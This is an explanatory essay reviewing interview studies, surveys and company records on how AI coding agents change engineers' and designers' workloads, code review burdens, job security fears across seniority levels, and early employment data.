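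Employers also influence the fear through what they reward. A product manager in the groups described the pressure to learn AI as "evolve or die". At the Danish company, a test manager linked the AI maturity ratings to news of job losses elsewhere, and was sure that fear drove her colleagues to use the tools. The ratings were meant to encourage experiments, but they discouraged her, and she avoided the more advanced tools because she thought a mistake would harm her more than it would harm others. "A tester is easier to fire than an architect," she said.

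Ghosh and colleagues interviewed eight IT workers as part of a group of 24 that also included restaurant and healthcare workers. Three of the eight were software engineers, and the others included machine learning engineers and a data analyst. The researchers coded the transcripts without a prepared scheme and then looked for themes. Four of the IT workers had no fear of a layoff, while three expected their job security to decline as AI improved. Each had first imagined an AI of their own choosing, ranging from editor plug-ins to robots, so they were not all assessing the same technology.

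Five of the eight also expected AI to shorten their working hours. One interviewee expected shorter hours only if his employer asked for the same amount of work as before. In the later Web Summit survey, most engineering and product staff reported a heavier workload.

### Reasons for feeling safe

Li, Cao and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 designers from 15 companies in Europe and the United States between April and July 2023 for *User Experience Design Professionals' Perceptions of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. They showed each designer four videos of AI tools at work, and five researchers coded the transcripts and sorted 415 statement cards into themes. Experienced designers trusted in their originality, empathy with users and ability to work with colleagues, and they expected people to keep making the final decisions. They worried more about beginners, who might lose the practice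 that builds those skills.

Part of that confidence came from the tools' faults. The designers complained of inaccurate text, low-quality images and code that did not do what they had asked for. Those complaints are weak evidence about 2026, when many designers ship AI-generated code. One participant said he might start to worry if AI could accurately simulate a designer's reasons for a decision. AI is now much closer to doing that than it was in 2023. Current models can argue fluently for almost any layout, although the argument may still rest on a wrong idea of what users need.

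Later studies of designers describe their role shifting towards choosing and directing. In *UXer-AI Collaboration Process for Enhancing Trust* (2025), most participants believed the designer's core role would stay the same, and four expected its scope to widen, with more time spent on defining problems and setting direction. *AI Tool Adoption and Loyalty among Product, Industrial, and UX/UI Designers* (2026) summarises interviews in which 20 expert industrial designers reported pressure to work faster and a risk of handing small decisions to the tool. Good judgement about a product consists largely of small decisions, so designers under time pressure could remain formally responsible for a product while the tool makes many of the decisions that shape it.

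**Judgement.** Some of the IT workers also believed that people would supply the judgement, and expected to remain "the brain" of any partnership with AI. AI agents can now often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled engineer a day or more, and make many of the choices involved. A manager at the Danish company described a developer who had not written a line of code in a month. The developer still had work to do, which supports the belief, but it doesn't show how many people the employer needs. In an invented example, ten engineers each spend 25 hours a week writing code and ten hours checking it. If agents take over all the writing and the checking takes twice as long, the team's weekly work falls from 350 hours to 200. Six people can do that, so four of the ten may lose their jobs even though checking still needs people.

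Somebody has to be **accountable** for the result. The Danish company's customers include public institutions, and its contracts and audits require it to explain how its software was developed. A scientist at Argonne made the same point about research, saying that readers can take up an error in a paper with its author but not with a chatbot. Improvements in AI weaken this reason less than the others, because a more capable agent still cannot bear legal responsibility or lose its professional reputation.

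Accountability protects fewer people than it seems to, because one person can sign off on a lot of work. That also explains why it made the Danish engineers so anxious. One had to read AI's output line by line because he would answer for it, and another said the work would go much faster if engineers were not responsible for the code. Employers who want that speed have a reason to ask for lighter checks, but so far most users supervise their agents.

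**Knowledge of the organisation.** An operations manager at Argonne was not worried about AI taking over because her team solved only specific problems, never general ones. An engineer at the Danish company thought his contribution was noticing what was missing from a solution. In 2023 or 2024, a chatbot had only the information about a company that someone pasted into it. An agent can now open the codebase, documentation and records of past faults if the company allows it.

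The Argonne data scientist who hoped to automate his job had already begun to hand over this kind of knowledge by summarizing his experience with different analysis techniques in text files for the AI to use. He thought the result was more useful to beginners than to himself. Once he has written down what he knows, the laboratory needs him less for that part of the job. Unwritten knowledge, such as why a particular customer refuses a standard design, protects a job better. Some other barriers are rules rather than limits on what AI can do. One Danish engineer's client required him to use only AI models that ran on the company's own computers, and the attempt failed for lack of computing power. A new contract or better hardware could quickly remove that obstacle.

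A scientist at Argonne pointed out that someone had to stand at the instrument to make sure a laser hit the right spot. That is a sound reason to feel secure about the hands-on part of his work, but it applies to few software engineers, designers or data analysts. It also covers only part of the scientist's own job, since colleagues at the laboratory were already testing AI for reconstructing images from instrument data, a task that had needed experts to adjust the settings.

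Several Argonne employees expected AI to help with tasks they would otherwise never get to. The scientist with the laser compared AI's programming to having a free junior scientist whom his group could not have afforded to hire. AI took no one's job in his group, but a better-funded group could choose between hiring a junior scientist and using the tool.

The managers at Argonne mostly expected to hire about the same number of people, but with different skills. One thought the laboratory might need slightly fewer scientists to run its instruments and more AI specialists. He was speaking in 2024 about a chatbot that few of his colleagues used regularly. A backlog protects jobs as long as an employer is willing to pay for the extra work, and the scientists who felt safe did not control the budgets that decide this.

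## Studies inside companies: who does which task, and how much work results

Staff at Argonne could only predict whether AI would help them with their backlog. Researchers can test such predictions inside companies by watching people work or analysing their work records. They find that people do take on more tasks, and that much of the extra effort falls on the colleagues who check the results.

### How extra tasks become normal work

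Xingqi Maggie Ye, a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, spent eight months studying a 200-person US technology company with broad access to generative AI. She attended meetings, watched how people moved between tasks and held more than 40 interviews across departments. Ye and Aruna Ranganathan, an associate professor, described the results in Harvard Business Review in February 2026. Ye explained them further in an interview with Counts, who works at the university's business school.

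Ye, who had no fixed hypothesis about whether AI reduces work, found that employees worked faster, did a wider range of tasks and worked during more hours of the day, often without being asked. The process starts when AI makes an unfamiliar task feasible. For example, a marketer who can't program can describe a web page and get a working draft without waiting for an engineer. Employees at the company took on work that had belonged to someone else, or that nobody would have attempted, and came to see it as part of their job.

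AI also made it easy to start a task at any moment. People sent prompts at lunch, before meetings and in the evening, and so lost some of their natural breaks. They kept several tasks going at once, with AI running in the background while they reviewed code or sat in a meeting.

Employees talked about momentum and new abilities while they were using the tools, but some felt busier, more stretched and less able to switch off when they looked back on their work as a whole. The same person could therefore give opposite answers to survey questions about her last session with AI and her last month at work.

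When people take on unfamiliar work, a specialist often has to check it. Software companies have a formal process for this. The person who changes the code submits a pull request, which is a set of proposed changes, and a colleague reads it and asks for corrections or approves it. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, studied this process at a large multinational company, apparently Microsoft, where three of the four work. They interviewed 24 developers, most of whom had heavy review loads, and surveyed 2,590 in July and August 2026. Respondents who had worked as developers before AI said whether common problems had become more or less frequent:

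| Problem for the reviewer | More frequent | Less frequent |
|---|---|---|
| The pull request was too large | 60% | 13% |
| The author could not explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% |
| The reviewer felt pressure to work faster | 42% | 13% |
| A poorly explained change took extra time to understand | 42% | 25% |
| The change lacked evidence of adequate testing | 34% | 34% |

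One interviewee tried to coach a code author's AI agent by writing review comments, but the agent never got the change right. They complained that the new arrangement left "zero responsibility on the authors". Interviewees also described code that passed its tests but was subtly wrong. One thought the risk was greater when the author did not know the codebase well, for example because they came from another team. One AI-written fix solved the reported problem but introduced a fault in the way people usually view their mail, which the team noticed only after adding the code to the product.

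Respondents answered from memory, and only 9% of the developers whom Newman and colleagues emailed took part, so frustrated reviewers may be overrepresented. Interviewees complained that authors handled their comments badly, but 31% of survey respondents said that authors ignored comments less often than before AI, and 24% said more often.

Ye describes the last step as a vicious cycle, in which greater output raises expectations, which push people to take on still more. Some of Newman and colleagues' interviewees felt this pressure from above. One mentioned a target of merging three pull requests a week, which rewards people for submitting code but not for checking a colleague's. Another said that leaders assume AI can finish a job in 40 minutes and don't plan time for review.

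Ye and Ranganathan studied one company and had no comparison group. A company with 200 employees can become busier for many reasons, such as a new product or an employee leaving without being replaced. Their study is better evidence of how AI can intensify work than of how often it does.

### Anthropic's study of its own staff

*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) found many of the same changes among people who use AI unusually heavily. In August 2025 the company surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. It also analysed 200,000 transcripts from February and August 2025 of staff using Claude Code, its coding agent.

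Anthropic was studying its own employees and its own product. About half the respondents answered a general invitation, the rest answered direct messages, and the interviewees were the first 53 to reply. Answers were not anonymous, and the first item in the *Claude at Work Survey* asks for the respondent's name. Employees may therefore have exaggerated how much Claude helped them. Their doubts are more credible, because an employee has little to gain from telling an AI company that its product might make her irrelevant.

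On average, staff said they used Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier, and that it raised their productivity by 50%. They estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened without it. This suggests that about 16% of all their work (27% of 59%) was new, such as dashboards, extra experiments and small repairs that teams usually postpone. The Argonne scientists hoped for this effect. The new work also means that a large productivity gain need not remove an equal amount of work from anyone's job.

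For most kinds of task, staff reported spending slightly less time and producing considerably more. Anthropic could not tell where the saved time went, so the study does not show whether anyone's working day became longer. Although average time fell slightly, some staff spent much more time on tasks when they used Claude, often because they had to clean up its code or work out what it did.

Much of the new work was outside people's own specialities. One engineer who normally works on servers and databases built a complex user interface with Claude, and the company's designers were surprised that he had done it. In the logs, non-technical employees used Claude Code mostly to fix technical problems, but 12.7% of their use was data science. Some of those analyses might once have gone to a data analyst.

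Staff said they mostly kept planning and design for themselves, but code design or planning rose from 1% to 10% of Claude Code use between February and August 2025. Anthropic's transcript sample shows only shares, so the total amount of planning with Claude is unknown. Several employees said the boundary between their tasks and Claude's kept shifting. They were using Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, which later models have surpassed, so the boundary has probably moved since.

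Many employees now ask Claude their questions first. One estimated 80% to 90% of their questions went to it. About half of those interviewed saw no change in how their team worked together, while others missed being asked questions. A senior engineer was sad that junior colleagues came with fewer questions but thought they got better answers and learned faster. Newman and colleagues found a similar loss in code review, where 62% of respondents said their exchanges with code authors felt less like mentoring than before and 19% disagreed. One reviewer felt like a go-between whose comments went straight to the author's AI.

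Many said it was hard to know what their careers would look like in a few years. One was optimistic about the near future but expected AI to "end up doing everything". Another felt they were "coming to work every day to put myself out of a job". Others planned to specialise or to spend more time agreeing with colleagues on what to build. Anthropic did not report how many people held each view.

### Mental effort at SAP

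Anthropic's employees judged their work from memory, including work from up to a year earlier. In *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026), Brandebusemeyer, Zunic and colleagues instead had 22 developers at the business-software company SAP rate each task as they worked. On the first and last days of the four-day study, the developers did assigned tasks while software recorded their screens. In between, they did their normal work and noted for each task whether they had used AI, how productive they felt and how much mental effort it took.

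In set tasks, developers who used either GitHub Copilot's code completion or its chat finished faster and reported a lighter workload than those without Copilot. Developers who used both in one task saw neither benefit, perhaps because switching between them took effort.

The result was the opposite on normal working days, when development tasks scored 4.72 for mental effort with AI and 4.14 without it. Productivity ratings were 3.93 and 3.72, a difference that could be chance. The developers may have used AI for harder tasks, which would have taken more effort anyway. Brandebusemeyer and colleagues think this is less likely, because participants said they used AI mainly for monotonous work. They attribute the extra effort to checking output and switching between tools. But "development tasks" covered everything from documentation to debugging, so the developers could still have used AI more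 for the demanding ones.

*The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of coding agents at one company, found that 51% of technical users said agents lowered their mental load and 31% said agents raised it. The SAP developers were mostly using chat and code completion, which may explain part of the difference. Agents also changed what people attempted. When 44 employees described work they had done only because they had an agent, just one said it would have happened anyway, only more slowly. The company also asked employees how many hours their tools had saved them, but the question did not cover time spent on colleagues' AI-generated material. If a tool saves one employee two hours and adds an hour to a reviewer's work, adding up the answers overstates the company's saving by an hour.

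The SAP developers also chose their biggest worries about AI from a list. They mostly picked introducing defects into their work, automating their job away, losing their skills, and AI being more of a gimmick than a help. Nobody picked the time needed to learn new tools. Brandebusemeyer and colleagues found that the developers did not split into one group that feared replacement and another that suspected AI was a gimmick. A developer can think that today's tool is overrated and still expect a later one to take her job. The study had only 22 volunteers from two sites in California, so it can't show how common either worry is among developers elsewhere.

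### Review load and working hours in company records

Activity records don't rely on people judging their own work accurately. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed about 300 million records from 718 firms, including code changes, completed tasks and calendar entries. The data came from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams. They compared changes at firms that adopted AI tools with changes over the same period at firms that had not yet adopted them. Coding agents increased lines of code by 30% and pull requests by 23%, but completed tasks did not rise significantly, and the results rule out a rise of more than 12%.

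Code review slowed the work, as reviews took longer, involved more comments and more often led to corrections. Chen and Stratton updated the paper in November with data up to August 2026. In *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, an account of the update, the software blogger Woodruff (2026) reports that the time from submission to approval rose by 56%. The labour spent writing code fell by 23%, and the labour spent reviewing it rose by 43%.

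An engineer's time could change by those two percentages without her working longer hours. Suppose she used to spend 20 hours a week writing code and 8 reviewing it. After changes of that size, she would spend about 15.5 hours writing and 11.5 reviewing, an hour less in total. Her mix of tasks would have changed more than her workload, although she might find the new mix more tiring. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 56% said code review drained them more than before and 24% disagreed.

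Woodruff had argued a few days earlier that most teams cope by approving changes without reading them properly, but withdrew the claim after reading the update. In the update, reviewers were spending more time on each change, and bug reports per developer had not changed significantly. This is compatible with the 47% of Newman and colleagues' respondents who more often fell short of the thoroughness they wanted, because a reviewer can spend an extra half hour on a pull request that has doubled in size and still read it less carefully.

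*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a study of more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub, found a similar bottleneck. Three generations of AI tools together raised the number of saved code changes by 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%.

AI can also review code, but it has not removed the problem. Of Newman and colleagues' respondents, 82% had used AI for reviewing, and most thought it made them faster. But those who used it found it slightly harder to keep up with reviews than those who did not, probably because people with too many reviews are the most likely to look for help. Newman and colleagues also cite a mid-sized company where AI reviews largely replaced human ones after managers ordered engineers to double their output with AI.

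There is less evidence on working hours. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) found that 37.2% of code changes involving AI fell outside normal working hours, compared with 35.8% of other changes, and found no consistent difference at weekends. The 1.4-point gap is small, but a record of saved code changes would miss much of what Ye observed, since a prompt sent over lunch may not lead to a change until mid-afternoon.

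Developers' impressions of how they spend their time are also hard to match with the logs. In *Evolving with AI* (2026), 57% of respondents said AI had reduced the time they spent coding. Yet the number of characters that AI users typed grew by an average of 587 a month, compared with 75 for non-users. The tools may not have caused the whole difference, because people who write more code each month may also be more willing to adopt AI.

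The longest reported hours come from press interviews. TechSpot's *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta say AI is making their jobs* (2026) reports that some OpenAI and Anthropic employees described working more than 90 hours a week during development pushes that last for weeks. Both companies are racing to release new models, which would probably mean long hours even without AI tools.

### A designer ships a small change

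Suppose customers of a banking app keep overlooking the button for disputing a charge, and the team's designer wants to move and reword it. The numbers here are invented. Before AI agents, such a change took the designer 15 minutes to request, an engineer an hour to code, and a second engineer 15 minutes to review. The engineers had time for four such requests a month.

The designer now gives the task to an agent and spends 45 minutes on it. *The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026), an observational study of 19 people using coding agents, divides this supervision into seven stages: planning, monitoring, waiting, reviewing, teaching the agent, fixing things by hand and saving instructions for next time. The participants included a product manager and a data analyst, but all had at least three years of software or research experience. The designer has no such experience,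 so she can judge the screen but can't tell whether the code is sound.

An engineer still has to approve the change. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (Hassan, 2026) examined 29,585 pull requests made with five AI coding tools and found that agents did much of the work but had almost no authority to merge it. In this case, the engineer finds that the agent has written a new button instead of reusing the app's standard one, and the designer can't tell him why, so his review takes 30 minutes instead of 15.

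| Hours per month | Before agents, 4 changes | With an agent, 4 changes | With an agent, 10 changes | With an agent, 16 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | 1 | 3 | 7.5 | 12 |
| Engineers, writing code | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Engineers, reviewing | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Engineers, total | 5 | 2 | 5 | 8 |

The designer's role has grown. At four changes a month the engineers save three hours, but the designer will probably make more than four, having no need to wait for the engineers. At ten changes the engineers are back to five hours, all spent on checking, and at 16 they are busier than before. The extra reviews are also hard to share out. According to Woodruff's account of the November update, people who already knew the code did 83% of reviews.

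If her manager comes to expect ten changes a month and doesn't reduce her other work, the designer works about an hour and a half more each week, which is the cycle Ye described. If she makes room by skipping a test with customers, the team ships more changes but knows less about whether they work.

The engineer who used to write the small changes has lost four hours of work a month, which would not be enough by itself to end his job. But if he spent most of his week on such requests, and product managers and marketers also start making their own changes, the company will need him less, and the colleague who reviews the changes will have more work. The company might keep both and give him some of the reviews, or not replace him when he leaves. Chen and Stratton found no significant effect of agents on employment in their data up to March 2026.

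The designer could lose work in the same way. Anthropic's engineer built his interface without a designer, and an engineer on the banking team could build a simple screen and ask the designer only to check it. In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), one participant said that everyone was now "basically a full-stack engineer" and that colleagues sometimes no longer needed to collaborate. The participants build coding agents for a living, so they are probably ahead of most teams.

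## How expectations differ with seniority

In the banking app example, the agent took over writing small code changes, which companies often give to new engineers to learn on. Review work grew, and most of it falls to people who already know the code. If this is typical, AI should worry junior staff more than senior staff. In surveys, people early in their careers do fear more for their own jobs, but senior specialists are the least willing to recommend their career to a newcomer, and experienced programmers report a larger change in what programming is like than less experienced ones do.

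### Fear for one's own job

In Anthropic's December 2025 interviews with Claude users, early-career people were much more likely than senior people to say that AI threatened their own role. Among those who specified who benefited from their extra productivity, 60% of early-career workers named themselves, compared with 80% of senior professionals.

The way Anthropic formed the groups probably widens both gaps. Nobody asked the interviewees about their career stage, so Claude inferred it from their other answers, which was possible for about half of them. Claude put people who mentioned homework in the early-career group and people who ran a business or hired staff in the senior group. The analysis therefore compares some students who have no job yet with some owners whom nobody can lay off. The gap between a junior and a senior engineer at the same company may well be smaller.

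In Anthropic's June 2026 survey, which asked workers directly about job loss, early-career workers worried about it most and reported the highest share of work that AI could do for them. In the UX Tools survey, individual contributors were also more likely than lead and principal designers to expect less job security.

In the newsletter survey, Segal and Rachitsky found that early-career individual contributors were the most destabilized group, at 27%. This figure almost certainly includes people who ticked "diminished" as well as those who ticked "destabilized". If the share grows with company size, as Segal and Rachitsky report, from 15% at companies of one to ten people to 23% at companies of more than 10,000, the overall average can't be as low as the 13.9% who ticked "destabilized". The right comparison is probably the 18.9% of all respondents who ticked either answer, which would make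 early-career staff about 1.4 times as likely as the average respondent to feel worse about their professional standing.

### Unsettled but optimistic

The same early-career staff were among the more optimistic about their careers, even though people who felt destabilized were much less optimistic than people who felt amplified across the whole sample. Both results can be true because most early-career staff did not feel destabilized.

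Junior employees can be more optimistic overall than senior employees even if more of them feel destabilized and destabilized employees are less optimistic at both levels. Suppose 27 of 100 junior employees feel destabilized, and 20% of those are optimistic, compared with 70% of the other 73. About 57 of the 100 are then optimistic. Suppose also that 18 of 100 senior employees feel destabilized, and 20% of those are optimistic, compared with 55% of the other 82. About 49 of the 100 are then optimistic.

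The invented numbers can hold only if juniors whom AI has not shaken are more hopeful than seniors in the same position. Age is one plausible reason. A 24-year-old designer has about forty years of work ahead of her, and she may expect to do well over that time even if she doesn't know which tasks will be hers next month. A 55-year-old with the same doubts has less time to recover from a bad decade. Early-career respondents with jobs were also hired recently, which is a good reason for optimism, though we can learn little from it about the applicants who were turned down.

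### Who would recommend the career

In the newsletter survey, the net promoter score for recommending one's own career to a friend starting out was -39 among all working respondents. Because 53% answered 6 or below, about 14% must have answered 9 or 10. The score was -49 for both senior and staff-level individual contributors, -23 for vice-presidents and -5 for founders.

The score can't rise with seniority at every level, although Segal and Rachitsky describe it as climbing steadily. If senior and staff contributors have the lowest scores, early-career contributors must score higher, so the score must drop somewhere in the first years of a career before it rises again among executives.

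Survivorship bias explains part of the rise at the top. Segal and Rachitsky point out that they surveyed only current founders, not those whose companies failed. Similarly, people who wanted to become vice-presidents but never did are counted under other roles. Vice-presidents are also recommending a job with more pay and more control over the work than less senior roles offer.

The question of whether people would recommend their field is about a friend's prospects, which helps to explain why so many who feel fine about their own answer negatively. A third of those who called themselves optimistic would not recommend it. One late-career respondent expected to be safe but did not expect to be able to hire and mentor new product managers, "which feels really crappy to say". Another could retire at any time and worried only about younger people.

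Developers sound more encouraging about coding as a skill than as a career. Salivio (2026), in *AI use rises as developers still value coding skills*, reports on a survey by DevITJobs, a job board for technology workers in Europe, with 15,729 responses. Of those who responded, 82% said that learning to code was still worthwhile, and 5% said that AI had made it no longer worth it. An engineer could think coding is worth learning and still tell a friend not to count on a programming job, for example because the friend would use the skill as a biologist.

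### What experienced programmers notice

Senior engineers may also have more to miss about programming without AI. Mali, Leinonen and Edwards (2026), in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience*, asked programmers to rate 26 statements about their work, such as "I enter a deep focus state where time passes unnoticed". Each person rated every statement twice on a five-point scale, once for programming with AI and once without it. The online survey ran from June to September 2026 and received 58 complete responses. Mali and colleagues excluded nine people who had never programmed with AI and one who had rushed, leaving 33 software engineers, nine students and six researchers or teachers.

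Twelve of the 26 statements got clearly different ratings. With AI, people reported searching documentation and forums much less (a drop of 1.73 points), reaching deep focus less often (1.23), having less control over the design of the code (1.17) and talking less with colleagues about technical problems (0.94). They also reported switching between tasks more, but almost no change in writing, restructuring or fixing code. Oddly, they rated "I write large blocks of original code from scratch" as highly as before, possibly because some of them counted the tool's code as their own.

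Mali and colleagues then averaged the differences for each person, after reversing the five statements that describe bad experiences. A negative average means that programming with AI came out less favourably:

| Years of programming | People | Average difference, with AI minus without |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 3 | +0.41 |
| 2 to 5 | 11 | -0.24 |
| 5 to 10 | 16 | -0.56 |
| 10 to 15 | 10 | -0.55 |
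| More than 15 | 8 | -0.92 |

The average was -0.10 for the 14 people with less than five years of experience, which is indistinguishable from no change, and -0.64 for the other 34. The gap of 0.54 could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9, so its direction is fairly well established in this sample but its size isn't. Mali and colleagues decided to compare the two groups only after collecting the data, and they call the comparison exploratory. The gap also appeared among software engineers alone, although only six of them had under five years of experience.

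About half of the gap comes from experienced people's higher ratings of programming without AI. They gave it 3.84 on average, against 3.56 from the less experienced, and they rated programming with AI slightly lower than the less experienced did. Twelve of the 14 less experienced people had programmed without AI for two years or less, so they had little basis for comparison. Some of the experienced group's preference may be nostalgia, since they were partly rating from memory and saw the two scales side by side.

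Prejudice could also contribute. The nine people who had never programmed with AI expected a much larger difference (-1.27) than users reported (-0.48). They also expected to write much less code, but users did not report doing so. Mali and colleagues suggest that experienced users may have brought similar expectations to their answers. They also suggest that the change may have been more abrupt for people who had long worked without AI, and that younger programmers may have taken it up so gradually that they hardly distinguish working with it from working without it.

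Spending less time searching forums lowers AI's average score, though plenty of engineers would be glad of it. Mali and colleagues also did not ask about job loss, so an engineer with 20 years' experience could give the most negative ratings and still be certain that her employer will keep her. Several of the Danish engineers were certain of keeping their jobs even as they mourned the work they used to do.

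### The first job

Surveys of staff often leave out people who haven't yet found a job, and students are the easiest of these people to find. Farooqi, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Job Anxiety in Post-Secondary Computer Science Students Caused by Artificial Intelligence*, recruited computer science students at the University of Toronto with flyers and through other participants. Twenty-eight students filled in a questionnaire, and 25 of them (18 undergraduates and seven master's students) took part in a 15-minute interview.

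Students' average agreement with "I am stressed or anxious about my future career prospects because of AI" was 4.54 on a scale of 1 to 7. Farooqi and colleagues stress that 23 of the 28 students chose 4 or higher, but 12 of those 23 chose 4, the midpoint. The other 11 must have averaged at least 5.8 to produce an overall average of 4.54. So a minority of students were very anxious, and most of the others were neutral.

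In the interviews, 13 of the 25 students said AI had discouraged them from becoming software engineers or developers. They mostly expected it to replace entry-level roles. One thought a senior developer with AI could do the work of three juniors. Even a student working as a software engineering intern, who did not think AI could replace the whole field, believed it could replace entry-level jobs. Several were adding AI courses or considering graduate school, though two of the AI students feared this would not protect them either. On average, the students leaned slightly against leaving computer science.

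Six of the seven international students felt extra pressure because they needed a job to qualify for permanent residence in Canada. Foreign graduates who can't find work may have to leave the country, whereas Canadian graduates can wait for the job market to improve. AI is a small part of that risk, but it makes a weak job market more dangerous for foreign graduates than for Canadians. The study's sample is small and may overrepresent students who worry about AI, since they had more reason to take part.

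Working developers share the students' view of junior jobs. In the DevITJobs survey of developers at all levels, 49% said AI makes it harder for junior developers to compete and 28% said it makes it easier, while 77% thought employers ask for too much experience for entry-level roles. A job board ran the survey through its own sites, so job seekers are probably over-represented, and people whose applications keep failing are more likely to think employers ask for too much.

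Salivio also reports that 28% of respondents in 2026 thought AI could take their own job within five years, up from 18% in 2024 and 21% in 2025. This is one of the few series on engineers' fear of job loss that run into 2026. The board's visitors may also have changed, since a year of layoffs would bring in more people who had just lost a job.

*AI is changing what it means to be a software developer* (Hale, 2026) reported in November that junior workers were scared for their long-term careers. The article almost certainly shares a source with Woollacott's account of the Adaptavist survey, because it appeared on the same day and, like the coverage of that survey, described developers using AI to keep managers happy. Woollacott's results on career progression cover developers at all levels, and respondents also mentioned a squeeze on mid-career staff.

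Some developers expect junior jobs to change instead of vanishing. In the *Dev Barometer 2025 White Paper*, a survey report by the software outsourcing company BairesDev, 58% of developers expected leaner teams as automation reduces entry-level tasks. But in what appears to be research by the same company, reported by IT Brief, 24% thought junior positions would need more analytical and AI-assisted skills, and another 24% expected the number of these positions to grow because of new products and markets. BairesDev sells developers' time, so it has an interest in that growth happening.

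### Why the levels differ

The simplest explanation for juniors' fear is that they do the tasks AI does best. They get small, well-described tasks that someone else can check, which are also the kind people hand to an AI agent. This fits Anthropic's 2026 survey, in which early-career users gave the highest estimates of how much of their work AI could do. Many respondents, especially the more experienced, named judgment and management as abilities that AI lacks. Senior jobs depend on those abilities, though senior people also have an obvious reason to rate them highly.

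Hartley and colleagues' surveys of US workers provide indirect support. Among people who used generative AI at work, those with above-median fear of losing their job to it were more likely to use it for programming, mathematics and technology design. Nearly half of those with below-median fear used it for writing, compared with about a third of the more fearful group. For each extra ten hours of use a week, people's estimates of their chance of losing their job to AI were 3.2 points higher, even within the same broad occupation and demographic group. Hartley and colleagues infer that people learn what AI can replace by watching it do the core of their job. A junior analyst whose whole job is writing queries would learn that quickly, while her manager, who uses AI to draft emails, might not. But worried people may also use AI more to keep up, and the newsletter survey found almost no link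 between how much of a job AI had taken over and fear of layoffs.

That explanation does not account for experienced engineers' complaints about the work itself. Those complaints may come from having spent years acquiring skills that AI now makes less necessary, which would fit Mali and colleagues' results and the interviews with long-serving engineers in Denmark. Pluralsight, a technology training company, coined the term "AI Skill Threat" for the fear that one's current skills will quickly become obsolete. But it found that this fear was more likely among engineers who believe strongly in competition and in showing "innate brilliance", beliefs that a beginner can hold as firmly as a veteran. Senior staff in the newsletter survey were also no more destabilized than juniors, which suggests that lost expertise is not the main thing that unsettles people.

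Concern for people entering the field fits the newsletter's recommendation scores, the two late-career comments, and the DevITJobs respondents who think AI has made things harder for juniors. It would explain how an engineer can be confident about her own job and still warn others against the career. But it can't fully explain the score of -49 among senior and staff contributors, because vice-presidents are also senior and their score is more than twenty points less negative. Senior and staff contributors may also be reacting to their own heavier workloads and less enjoyable work. A survey could separate these two explanations by asking them whether they would choose the same career again, as well as whether they would recommend it.

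Much of the optimism that surveys find among early-career workers may come from leaving out people who have not found jobs. Suppose that 60 of 100 graduates find a first engineering job, and that 30% of those 60 are pessimistic, compared with 80% of the other 40. A survey of employed juniors would find 30% pessimism, but the figure for all 100 graduates would be 50%. The evidence loosely fits this pattern. Anthropic's interviews, which included students, found much more fear early in a career, while the newsletter's early-career readers, who mostly have jobs in technology, were relatively hopeful.

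The age of survey respondents may show the same gap. The share of 18- to 24-year-olds in Stack Overflow's survey has fallen since 2022, according to LinearB, which sells software for managing engineering teams. LinearB links this to shrinking entry-level opportunities. But the share could also have fallen because young programmers switched from the site to AI, whether or not they have jobs.

Linux Pro Magazine's *Linux Foundation Report Indicates AI Driving Tech Hiring* (2026) reports that European organisations expected AI to have a net effect of +27% on technical hiring in 2026, but -3% on entry-level positions. Net figures like these usually subtract the share of employers who expect a decrease from the share who expect an increase, so they don't translate into numbers of jobs. A company that plans to hire fewer entry-level workers could turn away graduates while the juniors it already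 employs still feel secure.

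## Employment records compared with workers' expectations

Surveys of employed juniors leave out graduates who weren't hired, but payroll records can show a fall in hiring. Employment data can also show whether people are losing jobs they already have, which is the more common fear. Economists have found little sign of AI layoffs across the US economy, but they have found a large drop in employment among people in their early twenties in occupations exposed to AI, including software development. They disagree about how much of that drop AI caused.

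### How much job loss workers expect

US workers surveyed by Hartley and colleagues put the chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years at 20% on average, but their answers varied widely. Among workers who did not use generative AI at work, 53% put the chance below 5%. Among those who did, 40% put it below 5% and about 10% put it above 50%. Since the users' average was 25%, the remaining half must have averaged between 26% and 40%. Some of them may have answered 50% because they had no idea.

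Hartley and colleagues call these fears high because they rival workers' total perceived risk of losing a job for any reason, but the totals they cite cover one year and the AI question covers two. In 2024, US workers surveyed by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York put their chance of losing their job within 12 months at 13% on average. At that rate, the chance over two years would be about 24%. The 20% for AI is slightly below that total, but it would still make AI the cause of most of the job losses workers expect.

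The actual rate of job loss was about 16% a year, which comes to about 29% over two years, or less if the same people lose jobs repeatedly. Workers therefore expect no more job loss than usual, but they expect a new cause to account for most of it.

### Testing the fear with difference-in-differences

Hartley and colleagues tested whether people had already lost jobs because of AI using difference-in-differences, a method that compares how two groups change after an event that affects one of them more. Suppose employers advertise 1,000 programming jobs and 1,000 nursing jobs each month before ChatGPT's release, and 700 and 800 a month afterwards. AI has little effect on nursing adverts, so they probably fell by 200 because the whole economy slowed. The researchers would therefore attribute only 100 of the 300 lost programming adverts to AI.

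This comparison works only if both kinds of advert would have fallen equally without ChatGPT, an assumption economists call parallel trends. If higher interest rates hurt software companies more than hospitals, they account for part of the 100.

Hartley and colleagues compared 85 groups of occupations with different levels of exposure to AI after November 2022. They measured exposure with a score that Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024, which estimates how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could help people do in half the time or less, without loss of quality. Hartley and colleagues preferred this score to a measure of actual AI use because companies that are already cutting costs may push their staff to use AI, which would make AI appear to have caused cuts that were coming anyway.

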